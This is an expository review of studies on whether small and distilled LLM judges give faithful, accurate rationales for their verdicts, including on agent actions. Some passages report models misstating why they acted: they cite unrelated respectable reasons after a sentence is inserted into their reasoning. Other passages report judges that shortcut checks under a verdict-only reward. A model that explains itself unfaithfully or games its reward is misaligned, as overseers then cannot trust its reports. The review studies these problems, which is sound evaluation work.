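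Suppose the judge approves "take candle 3 from countertop 1" with the rationale that the player correctly takes the candle. Either the need for a candle or the "take" shortcut could explain this approval. The table shows the verdict each explanation predicts after an edit.

| Edit | Verdict if the need for a candle decides | Verdict if the word "take" decides | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
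| Delete candle 3 from the description of the countertop | "No", probably | "Yes" | "No" counts for the rationale and "Yes" against it, but only weakly |
| Change the instruction to "put two bars of soap in a drawer" | "No" | "Yes" | "No" counts for, "Yes" against |
| Add earlier steps that put both required candles in the drawer | "No" | "Yes" | "No" counts for, "Yes" against |
| Rename the candles as mugs everywhere | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" settles nothing; "No" suggests that the word "candle" matters |
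| Change "take" to "pick up" | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" counts for, "No" against |
| Change "take" to "look at" | "No" | "No" | "No" settles nothing; "Yes" counts against both explanations |

Changing the instruction is a better test than deleting the candle because the edited log is something the judge could really encounter. Deleting the candle creates a log that contradicts itself, since the agent now takes something that isn't there. A judge that understands the task might then answer "No" because the action is impossible, or "Yes" because it assumes the description is incomplete.

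Changing "take" to "pick up" has a different weakness. ALFWorld uses a fixed set of commands, and a judge trained on them may do badly with any other wording. If the judge also rejects unfamiliar synonyms for "open" and "go to", its "No" to "pick up" is weak evidence about the word "take" in particular.

The experimenter should look at the probability of "Yes" as well as the verdict. An edit that lowers this probability from 0.97 to 0.55 removes much of the support for the verdict without changing it. If the judge's output varies at random, the test also needs a control with unedited examples, as the truncation tests do.

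One example can show that a rationale is misleading in that case, but estimating how often this happens requires many examples. If a judge approves 200 "take" actions but changes every answer to "No" when the instruction no longer calls for the object, a shortcut of approving any "take" action can't explain those approvals. If 120 answers change to "No" and 80 stay at "Yes", the judge probably relies on the task in some situations and on the verb in others.

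### A true reason can be incomplete

These tests can go wrong when a verdict has more than one sufficient reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family's assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which bars it from admission. Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, correctly explains that the assets are too high. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be rejected because of the home.

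The same thing can happen with the candle judge. Suppose both candles are already in the drawer and the agent picks up a bar of soap. The judge writes, "No. The task doesn't need soap." If an experimenter replaces the soap with a third candle, the verdict is still "No", because the task is already complete. This doesn't show that the soap had nothing to do with the original verdict. If the experimenter instead empties the drawer but leaves the soap, the verdict is also "No". It would change to "Yes" only if the experimenter made both edits.

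Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision. When a denial has several independent reasons, the explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from each. Arunkumar tested 20 models on denials from seven sets of rules covering benefits and access to computer systems. The rules made the decisions and the models only explained them, so the results show whether the explanations were complete, not whether a model reports its own reasons.

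The researcher selected denials that had several reasons. Models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave valid explanations for 23% to 70% of them, compared with 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped the 8-to-21-billion-parameter models considerably, but they still gave valid explanations for only 43% of denials with four or more independent reasons.

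Checking that a stated reason is true doesn't show whether it is the real one. Three judge models rated the reasons as correct in 84% to 89% of cases, and the ratings hardly distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, separated the two almost perfectly when asked whether changing the cited facts would reverse the decision. A reviewer who wants to predict a feedback model's verdicts could ask the same question about its rationales.

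### Predicting verdicts from rationales

A rationale can also be tested for usefulness by checking whether it helps a reader predict the verdict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. The obvious measure is how often the observer predicts correctly when given the input and the explanation, but an explanation can make prediction trivial by giving away the answer. For example, the word "correctly" in "The player correctly takes the candle" reveals a "Yes", even to a reader who knows nothing about the task.

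Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They first check whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, and use the result to sort the examples into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group, they calculate the gain *G*, which is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the average of the two gains:

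$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak the verdict. Those 90 raise the reader's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises 17 points, from 78% to 95%. The adjusted score is only 5 points because it gives the two groups equal weight, averaging a 20-point gain with a 10-point loss.

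Human explanations in the study leaked the answer about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on sentence pairs, so leaking isn't a fault in itself. The adjustment for leakage is needed because a leaked answer hides whether the rest of the explanation is informative.

Hase and colleagues used explanations written by people to train T5-Base, a model with about 220 million parameters, to answer questions and write explanations. The observer was another T5-Base model. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of outputs that the observer predicted correctly from the input and explanation, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

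| Who explained, and how | Sentence pairs: accuracy | Sentence pairs: LAS | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| T5, after seeing its answer | 99.97 | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| T5, without seeing its answer | 93.7 | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| T5, one explanation for each possible answer before choosing | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

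When T5 explained an answer it had already given, the observer predicted almost every answer on the sentence pairs, but the adjusted score was barely above zero. On common-sense questions, the adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero.

The explanations that T5 wrote without seeing its answer made predictions worse on both tasks. These results suggest that a judge trained to produce verdicts and rationales as separate tasks, as Hsieh and colleagues trained their student models, should at least receive its own verdict before explaining it.

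T5 produced its best explanations when it wrote one for every possible answer and a second model then used them all to choose an answer. A judge could similarly write a case for "Yes" and a case for "No" before deciding, although it would have to write twice as much.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not track the adjusted scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A reviewer who likes a judge's rationales may therefore be responding to how clearly they restate the verdict.

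*Do Models Explain Themselves?* proposes asking about altered inputs, which makes leakage less of a problem. A rationale that reveals a "Yes" for taking the candle doesn't directly reveal the verdict when the task calls for soap. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted another model's behaviour on related inputs 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when given its explanation of one decision. This reduced their errors by 11.0% to 36.5%, so most of the errors remained.

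### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues compared 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each model family, larger models did better on the word-insertion test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend when models had to edit an input to change their own prediction. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate. At that rate, a judge with 8 billion parameters would succeed about 36 percentage points more often than one with 1 billion.

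This seems to contradict the truncation tests by Lanham and colleagues, in which smaller models often looked more faithful. But Siegel and colleagues point out that truncation shows whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while inserting words shows whether the explanation mentions what influenced the answer. A small model may need its written steps to reach an answer and still be poor at identifying which part of the input mattered.

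*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but that size made no consistent difference above a modest level of capability. Siegel and colleagues also warn that in their tasks, a convincing reason is usually the real one. For example, a model that answers common-sense questions correctly is probably using the considerations a person would give. Their results are less informative about a judge that reaches many of its verdicts through a shortcut, because explaining those verdicts faithfully would mean giving a reason that nobody would find convincing.

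Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether inserting a sentence into a model's private reasoning changes its answer. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and the inserted sentence told the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. One version gave a moderate justification, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the other gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The models normally included the expected name more than 99% of the time, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model included it only 14% of the time after the moderate version and 8% after the extreme one.

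The researchers then asked each model why it had left out the name. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the inserted reason in 14.2% of cases for the moderate version and 1.0% for the extreme one. For the 235-billion-parameter model in the same family, the figures were 70.9% and 17.9%. In the other cases, the models tended to give an unrelated but respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

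This result is a reason not to rely on follow-up questions. A reviewer who asks a small judge why it approved an action may get a sensible answer that is unrelated to the actual cause. However, the result did not come from judging tasks, and two model sizes from one family can't establish a trend.

### Using a separate model to detect bias

If judges' explanations rarely include what biased their verdicts, another model might find it. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to detect this bias. Their Reasoning-based Bias Detector takes the judged material and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If the label is "biased", the judge receives the analysis and decides again.

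The researchers built the training data with something like a cue test. They altered examples to push the judge toward the wrong answer, such as by adding a false claim that 90% of people preferred it. If the judge was right before the change and wrong after it, they labelled the verdict as biased. A larger model then analysed each case, and the researchers trained the detector on the roughly 1,670 analyses that reached the correct label.

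They covered four biases: a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to answer order, agreement with a claimed majority, and a preference for a cheerful tone. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37 percentage points on the length examples, 10 on the majority examples and 9 on the tone examples. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge rose from 20% to 92% on the length examples.

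Those examples were artificial and paired a correct answer of about two tokens with a wrong one of about 139. On two outside benchmarks where the answers differed less in length, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 11 and 7 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on the labels alone. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on new examples in which the longer answer was always right. It had evidently learned to treat the choice of a longer answer as a sign of bias. The researchers thus showed that a trained model had learned the same kind of shortcut as approving every action that begins with "take". The detector trained on written analyses did much better on the same examples.

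A detector can therefore catch some biases that a judge's own rationale leaves out. But it was trained to look for four known biases, and a reliance on the word "take" isn't one of them. Even the best version misclassified one verdict in six on a test where half the verdicts were biased. Its analysis is also another model's explanation of the judge's error, based on the judge's output rather than its internal computation. The improved verdicts show that the analyses are useful, but not that they identify the true cause.

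### What carries over to distilled judges

Marioriyad and colleagues tested general models as judges, most of them very large, while Tapwal and colleagues tested small models with no special training as judges. Neither group tested a small model that had learned to write rationales from a teacher model.

Yang and colleagues did include a distilled judge in one comparison, a larger version of Prometheus 2 that combines eight 7-billion-parameter networks. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer, this judge chose the right one only 1.4% of the time. A general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 66% of the time. Training a model as a judge therefore doesn't necessarily protect it from irrelevant cues. The comparison covered only verdicts, so we don't know whether the rationales mentioned the supposed majority.

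For rationales, the nearest equivalent to the 2024 feedback model is the T5 model in Hase and colleagues' study. Both are small T5-type models trained to give an answer and then explain it in someone else's style. Once leakage was removed, T5's explanations did little or nothing to help an observer predict its answers. This is only suggestive evidence about the feedback model, because the tasks differed and T5 was trained on explanations written by people rather than GPT-4.

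Distilled judges may mention irrelevant cues even less often than general models do, because of the reasons they are trained on. In the 2024 method, GPT-4's reasons describe how an action helps with the task. A student trained to write reasons like "the player takes the candle" has seen no examples that give a label or a verb as the reason, and writing one would raise its training loss. The size of the verdict shift is harder to guess. If a student was trained on a single input format, its verdicts might not change when a label is added, or the unfamiliar sentence might change them for reasons unrelated to the label's meaning.

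For such a judge, it would be more useful to test features that already vary in its training data, such as the verb, the length of the attempt, or whether the agent has visited the same place before, because a student could have learned these shortcuts from its teacher's labels. A model with 770 million parameters is also small enough to run on thousands of edited steps, so the people who train a feedback model can test its rationales before asking reviewers to rely on them.

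## How often small judges' rationales are correct

A rationale that leaves out the real cause of a verdict can still help a reviewer if what it says is true and relevant. There is little evidence on how often small judges meet that standard. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) comes closest to a direct count, reporting that 80% to 86% of the explanations from a 7-billion-parameter judge were of high quality. Other studies measure whether a rationale fits its verdict or gives the same reasons that people gave. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

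### Kinds of error

The table shows five ways the candle judge's output could be wrong. As before, the agent takes a needed candle from the countertop, so the correct verdict is "Yes".

| Error | What the judge writes | What a reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Yes. The player takes the candle from the bathroom shelf." | The log |
| True but irrelevant point | "Yes. The player picks up only one object." | The instruction |
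| Generic phrase | "Yes. This action makes progress toward the goal." | A few other rationales with the same wording |
| Text that contradicts the verdict | "Yes. The task doesn't call for a candle." | Only the output |
| Unusable output | "Partly productive." | Nothing, since software can reject it |

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early catalogue of such errors in a distilled judge. They used GPT-4's outputs to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that compares a text, such as a machine translation, with a reference version. The judge lists up to five errors, with the location, type, severity and explanation of each. Its score is the sum of the penalties, −1 for each minor error and −5 for each major one. Because the score is calculated from the rationale, an invented error lowers it directly.

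The catalogue has ten kinds of failure. Six affect one field of an entry, for example when the stated type doesn't match the explanation. The other four invalidate the whole entry, for example when the judge lists the same error twice or calls correct wording an error. In one case, a translation mentioned a "family love reading" activity, and the judge reported a major error because the translation had supposedly added the phrase "whole family loves reading". That phrase appears only in the reference. A reviewer could catch this with a text search, but the translation would already have lost five points.

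Some of these failures may come from the teacher, GPT-4. In one published training example, GPT-4 was prompted to insert a major grammar error. It wrote "making the reader bored with too many details", which is grammatical, and explained that the phrase changed the meaning. A student model that copies this example learns to label a change of meaning as a grammar error.

Biskupski and Kleber give an example of an explanation that conflicts with its verdict. A user asked how to steal valuable art, and a model replied that this was illegal and advised against it. Qwen2.5 7B, acting as the judge, correctly decided that the reply did not promote illegal behaviour. But its explanation ended with the false claim that the reply did not completely avoid telling the user how to identify valuable art. The reply contained no such information, and the claim supports the opposite verdict. The prompt asked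 for the explanation before the verdict, but this did not prevent the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues, whose study includes the advertisement example, give a newer list of seven flaws in rationales from judges that compare two answers. Several are forms of vagueness, such as calling an answer more correct without citing evidence, praising one answer without mentioning the other, or making a claim that nobody could check. None covers a specific but false statement, so a judge could write that a 90-character advertisement had 140 characters without showing any of the seven flaws.

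### Output that software cannot read

Some small judges often fail to give a readable verdict. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 general models on 15 examples, asking for JSON (a text format with labelled fields) with one field for the explanation and one for the verdict. They dropped seven models that followed this format less than 90% of the time. These were a 3-billion-parameter Granite model and every model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, except the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

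Bigger models also had trouble with longer and more complicated inputs. One task was to decide whether an attempt to trick a model into answering a harmful request had succeeded, and each example contained two questions and two answers. With the longest prompt, open models of up to 32 billion parameters formatted only 74% to 85% of their outputs correctly. In another task, two models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters sometimes called two statements "somewhat similar", although the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar".

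*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found higher failure rates in a test covering English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair of answers, the judges chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that software could recover, averaged over the languages.

| Judge | All criteria together: verdicts only | All criteria together: with rationales | One criterion at a time: verdict only | One criterion at a time: with a rationale |
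|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 62.7 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.2 | 89.7 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74.3 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, size undisclosed | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

When the judges handled all the criteria together, asking for rationales raised the share of valid verdicts from the three smallest judges by an average of 10.9 percentage points, even though one might expect a small judge to make more formatting mistakes when it has to write more.

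Mikhailov and colleagues measured how writing rationales affects verdicts using macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie". When the judges handled all the criteria together, rationales raised macro-F1 by 7.0 points for the three smallest judges but lowered it for six of the nine larger ones. Because unreadable verdicts counted as errors, at least part of the small judges' gain must come from giving a readable answer more often. For the seven judges that nearly always gave valid verdicts, rationales made no difference on average when they handled the criteria together and lowered macro-F1 by 2.0 points when they handled them one at a time.

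### Accurate verdicts without any rationale

The accuracy of a judge's verdicts is weak evidence about its rationales, because a small judge can be accurate without writing any. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them specially trained for judging. Each judge read a question, the right answer and a model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. One setting limited the judge to ten tokens, enough only for the verdict, and the other let it reason for up to 8,192 tokens first.

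The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each setting. The last column gives the same models' accuracy in PRIMEAPE, where there is no right answer and the reference is a human preference.

| Judge | Checking solutions: verdict only | Checking solutions: after reasoning | Predicting human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 68 | 76 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43 | 66 | not tested |
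| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 88 | 88 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77 | 87 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87 | 84 | 28 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 90 | 87 | not tested |

Phi-4-mini was right 88% of the time with no rationale, and reasoning did not help it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly worse after reasoning. Across the judges that Laddha and colleagues could test both with and without reasoning, reasoning tended to lower accuracy on mathematics, where a judge can simply compare two numbers, and to raise it on common-sense questions. On one common-sense test, reasoning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

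The high figures for checking solutions should be read with some caution, because many of the solutions were correct. In one of the eight question sets, the two models that wrote the solutions solved about 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that always answered "Correct" would have scored about 89% there.

The figures for human preferences are low partly because unreadable verdicts count as wrong. Among readable verdicts, the three small judges were right roughly 37% to 43% of the time, whereas always answering "tie" would have been right 48% of the time. The two tests differ in language, subject and number of possible verdicts, so the missing answer key can't explain the whole gap. Still, a judge's score at checking solutions against an answer key is a poor guide to how well it will do without one.

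Separate error rates for verdicts and rationales also don't show how often both are right. Suppose a judge gets 87 of 100 verdicts and 83 of 100 rationales right. If its errors overlap as much as possible, both are right in 83 outputs. If they overlap as little as possible, both are right in only 70. A faulty rationale might alert a reviewer to a wrong verdict. Every wrong verdict has a faulty rationale in the first case, but none does in the second, where the rationales for wrong verdicts are correct in what they say.

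### What human ratings measure

Biskupski and Kleber inspected explanations from three judges. They chose GPT-4o for its accurate verdicts, QwQ (an open model with 32 billion parameters) for its trained reasoning, and Qwen2.5 7B as a small model they expected to do worse. They prompted the judges to write at most 50 words per explanation and mention the parts of the answer that mattered for the decision. Up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ were of high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the prompt.

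At those rates, someone who read 300 of the small judge's explanations would come across 42 to 60 poor ones. Biskupski and Kleber say that the poor explanations usually did not fit the verdict or were too general.

It is hard to know how reliable these percentages are, because Biskupski and Kleber audited only a subset of the outputs and don't state how many explanations they read, who rated them or what counted as high quality. If they read 50 for each prompt, the difference between 80% and 86% is three explanations. The ratings also mix correctness with agreement with the human annotator. Biskupski and Kleber say the few insufficient explanations from the two larger models came from interpreting the task differently from the annotator and were not necessarily incorrect.

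They conclude that good explanations and accurate verdicts go together, because the model with the worst explanations also had the least accurate verdicts of the three. But comparing three models can't show that this holds within one judge. A reviewer needs to know whether a poor explanation from Qwen2.5 7B means its verdict is more likely to be wrong. In the artwork example, the verdict was right even though the explanation was poor.

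Biskupski and Kleber also asked judges to review their own explanations and verdicts and correct any errors. This made the verdicts of nearly every judge less accurate, with the largest drops for Qwen2.5 7B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Small judges that write poor explanations apparently also struggle to notice the flaws in them.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, a stronger model, check each of their judge's reports by answering specific questions, such as whether the stated location appears in the text and whether the explanation fits the stated error type. They used the answers to calculate an alignment score, which is the share of a report's fields that are correct. A report that lists four errors has 16 fields, four for each error. If one failure makes all four fields of an entry wrong and another makes a single field wrong in a different entry, 11 fields remain correct and the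 score is 11/16, or about 0.69. Xu and colleagues then had their judge write several reports on the same text, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the judge further on the reports they kept.

The extra training raised the human ratings by 13.7%. The increase is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't measure how many reports were right. If the figure is a relative gain, it could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.57 or from 0.80 to 0.91.

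A preference rating gives even less information about correctness. When Kim and colleagues asked people to compare feedback on the same response, participants favoured feedback from the team's 13-billion-parameter distilled judge, Prometheus, over feedback from its teacher, GPT-4. But a preference is relative, so both pieces of feedback could still contain false statements. Feedback that names a definite fault is likely to seem more useful than a cautious remark, and a reader who doesn't check the response can't tell whether the fault exists.

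These favourable ratings also don't rule out mediocre verdicts, since the same judge's scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4's on ordinary chatbot responses. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 gave less accurate verdicts on seven of the eight tasks than Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained as a judge. They suggest that Prometheus 2 did worse because it had no reference answers and had to give yes-or-no verdicts, a format it had not learned.

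### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

PRIMEAPE contains 2,205 pairs of answers with human preferences and the reasons for them, so researchers can examine rationales and verdicts together. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer on every criterion and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested what verdict people would infer from 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the question or the two answers. Readers could identify the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales when it agreed with the human preference and from 87% when it disagreed. When it disagreed, only 2% of the rationales pointed to the answer humans preferred.

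The judges argued for wrong verdicts as clearly as for right ones, so checking whether a rationale matched its verdict did not help find the wrong ones. The readers noticed reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of the rationales. That is much rarer than Biskupski and Kleber's description of Qwen2.5 7B would suggest, but nine of the twelve judges in this sample were larger than that model or of undisclosed size.

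For the per-judge results, Mikhailov and colleagues used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. The table gives these results in percent. The first two columns show how often the rationale implies the judge's own verdict and how often it implies the human verdict. Coverage is the average probability that the judge's rationale implies a sentence of the human rationale. Contradiction is the average probability that a sentence in the judge's rationale conflicts with the human rationale.

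| Who wrote the rationale | Implies the judge's verdict | Implies the human verdict | Coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 63.4 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.3 | 44.7 | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.1 | 42.3 | 25.1 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 73.7 | 46.9 | 25.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 70.8 | 50.5 | 29.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 | 58.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
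| People | n/a | 82.7 | n/a | n/a |

The three small judges' rationales had the weakest connection to their verdicts. Some of this may be measurement error, since the inference model agreed with human readers on 95% of the sampled rationales from one judge but only 54% of those from another. The small judges did not stand out in how much of the human reasoning their rationales covered or how often they contradicted it. On both measures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored about the same as the 70-billion-parameter one. Gemini's rationales contradicted the human ones most, perhaps because they make more definite claims.

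Averaged over all the judges, rationales for wrong verdicts differed from rationales for right ones. When the judges handled all the criteria together, coverage was 36% for right verdicts and 21% for wrong ones, while contradiction was 7% for right verdicts and 13% for wrong ones. But a reviewer would need a human rationale to compare against to notice this difference, and would then already have a human verdict.

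In this study, a verdict counts as wrong when the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed. When they disagree about naturalness or overall quality, the judge and the annotator could both be reasonable. In one example, two answers listed the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred the longer, more detailed list. Gemini chose the other, with the objection that the detailed list presented general benefits of online software as features that set one product apart. If that objection is true, the rationale is correct and relevant even though the verdict counts as an error.

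### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

Wang and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score called rationale consistency, which measures whether the judge gives the same reasons as people do. It is different from verdict-rationale consistency, despite the similar name.

They started with 1,000 pairs of answers for which people had written reasons. GPT-5 split each set of reasons into three to seven separate points and discarded vague remarks. The judge then lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 (no match) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't count several times. For *N* pairs of answers, the score is:

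$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here |*H*ₖ| is the number of human reasons for pair *k*, and *S*ₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching can reach.

In the advertisement example, two judges gave different reasons for the same verdict. People criticized response A for leaving out the product's name, using hashtags and exceeding the 100-character limit, and response B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose B. The rationale from o3 included every criticism except the one about hashtags, so it scored 75%. The rationale from o3-mini cited the label "Under 100 Characters", the emoji and the clear separation between options, and scored 0%. The criticism about length is correct only if hashtags count toward the limit, in which case three of A's four advertisements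 exceed it.

Over the whole test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rationale consistency of only about 40%.

The 40% is the share of the human reasons that the judge found, so it does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were false. A true reason that no annotator mentioned does not raise the score. For example, Response B did label its options clearly, but the judge got no credit for pointing this out. A false reason does not lower the score, except by taking up one of the five places on the list. Rationale consistency is therefore closer to a measure of relevance, or of Sun and colleagues' "coverage", than of truth.

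The score also doesn't measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, but the term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training, and nothing in the example shows deception. If the label and the emoji determined o3-mini's verdict, its rationale was faithful, and the 0% shows only that its reasons were shallow. Conversely, a judge could score well by listing the points that people usually make, even if an unrelated shortcut determined its verdict.

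### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

A score for reasons can also serve as a training signal. Wang and colleagues trained two judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They multiplied the usual reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

In this formula, *m*ₖ is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and *P*ₖ is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. If the verdict is right, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the same two reasons were fourth and fifth on the judge's list, the reward would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0, however good the reasons are.

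The table shows the effect on rationale consistency in percent, first on data similar to the training data and then on creative writing.

| Training | Similar data | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

The middle row is direct evidence of a problem with rewarding only verdicts. During training, the judge's reasons moved further from the human ones, even though its verdicts earned almost the same reward as the other judge's. Wang and colleagues found that it stopped doing laborious checks and relied instead on clues that took less work. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell below 0.1%.

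The combined reward also improved the verdicts. The 14-billion-parameter judge trained with it scored 79.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% for the version rewarded only for its verdicts. Apparently, learning to look for the flaws that people find helped the judge recognise the better answer.

The rise from 25% to 37% mostly did not carry over to creative writing, where the judge beat the base model by only 1.4 points. The judge may have learned which criticisms people tend to make in the kinds of conversation it trained on, more than how to check carefully in general.

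Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. It then gave verdicts that did not follow from those reasons, because it wasn't rewarded for getting the verdict right. Giving good reasons and reaching a verdict that matches them are evidently separate skills, and training that rewards only one can make the other worse.

This kind of training requires people to write down their reasons for many verdicts. A larger model could write them more cheaply, but Wang and colleagues advise against relying on one yet because even the strongest models they tested gave fewer than half of the reasons that people gave. A student distilled from such a model would learn from rationales that omit most of the reasons a human reviewer would give.

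## Rationales for verdicts on agents' actions

Most tests of rationales use text answers, which are complete when the judge reads them. A verdict on an agent's action is harder to justify because the action's value often depends on later steps. The judge also works from a record that may omit the deciding evidence or be too long for a small model to use fully.

### An action that pays off five steps later

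Suppose the agent that must put two candles in a drawer stands at drawer 1 with empty hands. At step 3 it opens the drawer, finds nothing and walks away. It checks a shelf at step 4, goes to a countertop at step 5, takes a candle at step 6 and returns to the drawer at step 7. At step 8 it puts the candle straight in, because the drawer is already open.

Opening the drawer was productive because it left one fewer action to finish the task. But a judge that reads only as far as step 3 might output, "No. The player opens an empty drawer and finds no candle." A reviewer who checked this explanation against the log would find it accurate and might accept the wrong verdict. The correct verdict is yes because the task will later require putting a candle in the drawer, which must be open first.

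Reading the whole trajectory helps a judge model less than one might expect. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of agents' attempts at the tasks. They then gave each complete attempt to three OpenAI models and compared the models' labels with the human ones. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with each model at its highest reasoning effort.

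| Who judged | Does this step complete the subgoal? | Does this step make progress? |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | 97.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 94.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 93.3 | 52.8 |

All three models recognised a completed subgoal nearly as well as people did. A feedback model has to judge progress, and on that the smallest model did little better than guessing would if both labels were equally common. Some steps are also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues note that if an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably defend either label. Both rationales would be true, so checking their facts would not settle which verdict to keep.

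### What the judge gets to read

A judge usually receives only part of the record of an agent's run. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge receives the agent's actions and reasoning at every step, but only the first and last screenshots and a text version of the final page. It depends largely on the agent's own description for anything that appeared on screen in between.

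Sometimes the evidence for a verdict is never all on screen at once. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives the example of a terminal whose earlier output has scrolled out of view. The paper's language-model judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for a program that inspected the application's state directly. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual requirements, but each task has several requirements, and one mistake can change the verdict.

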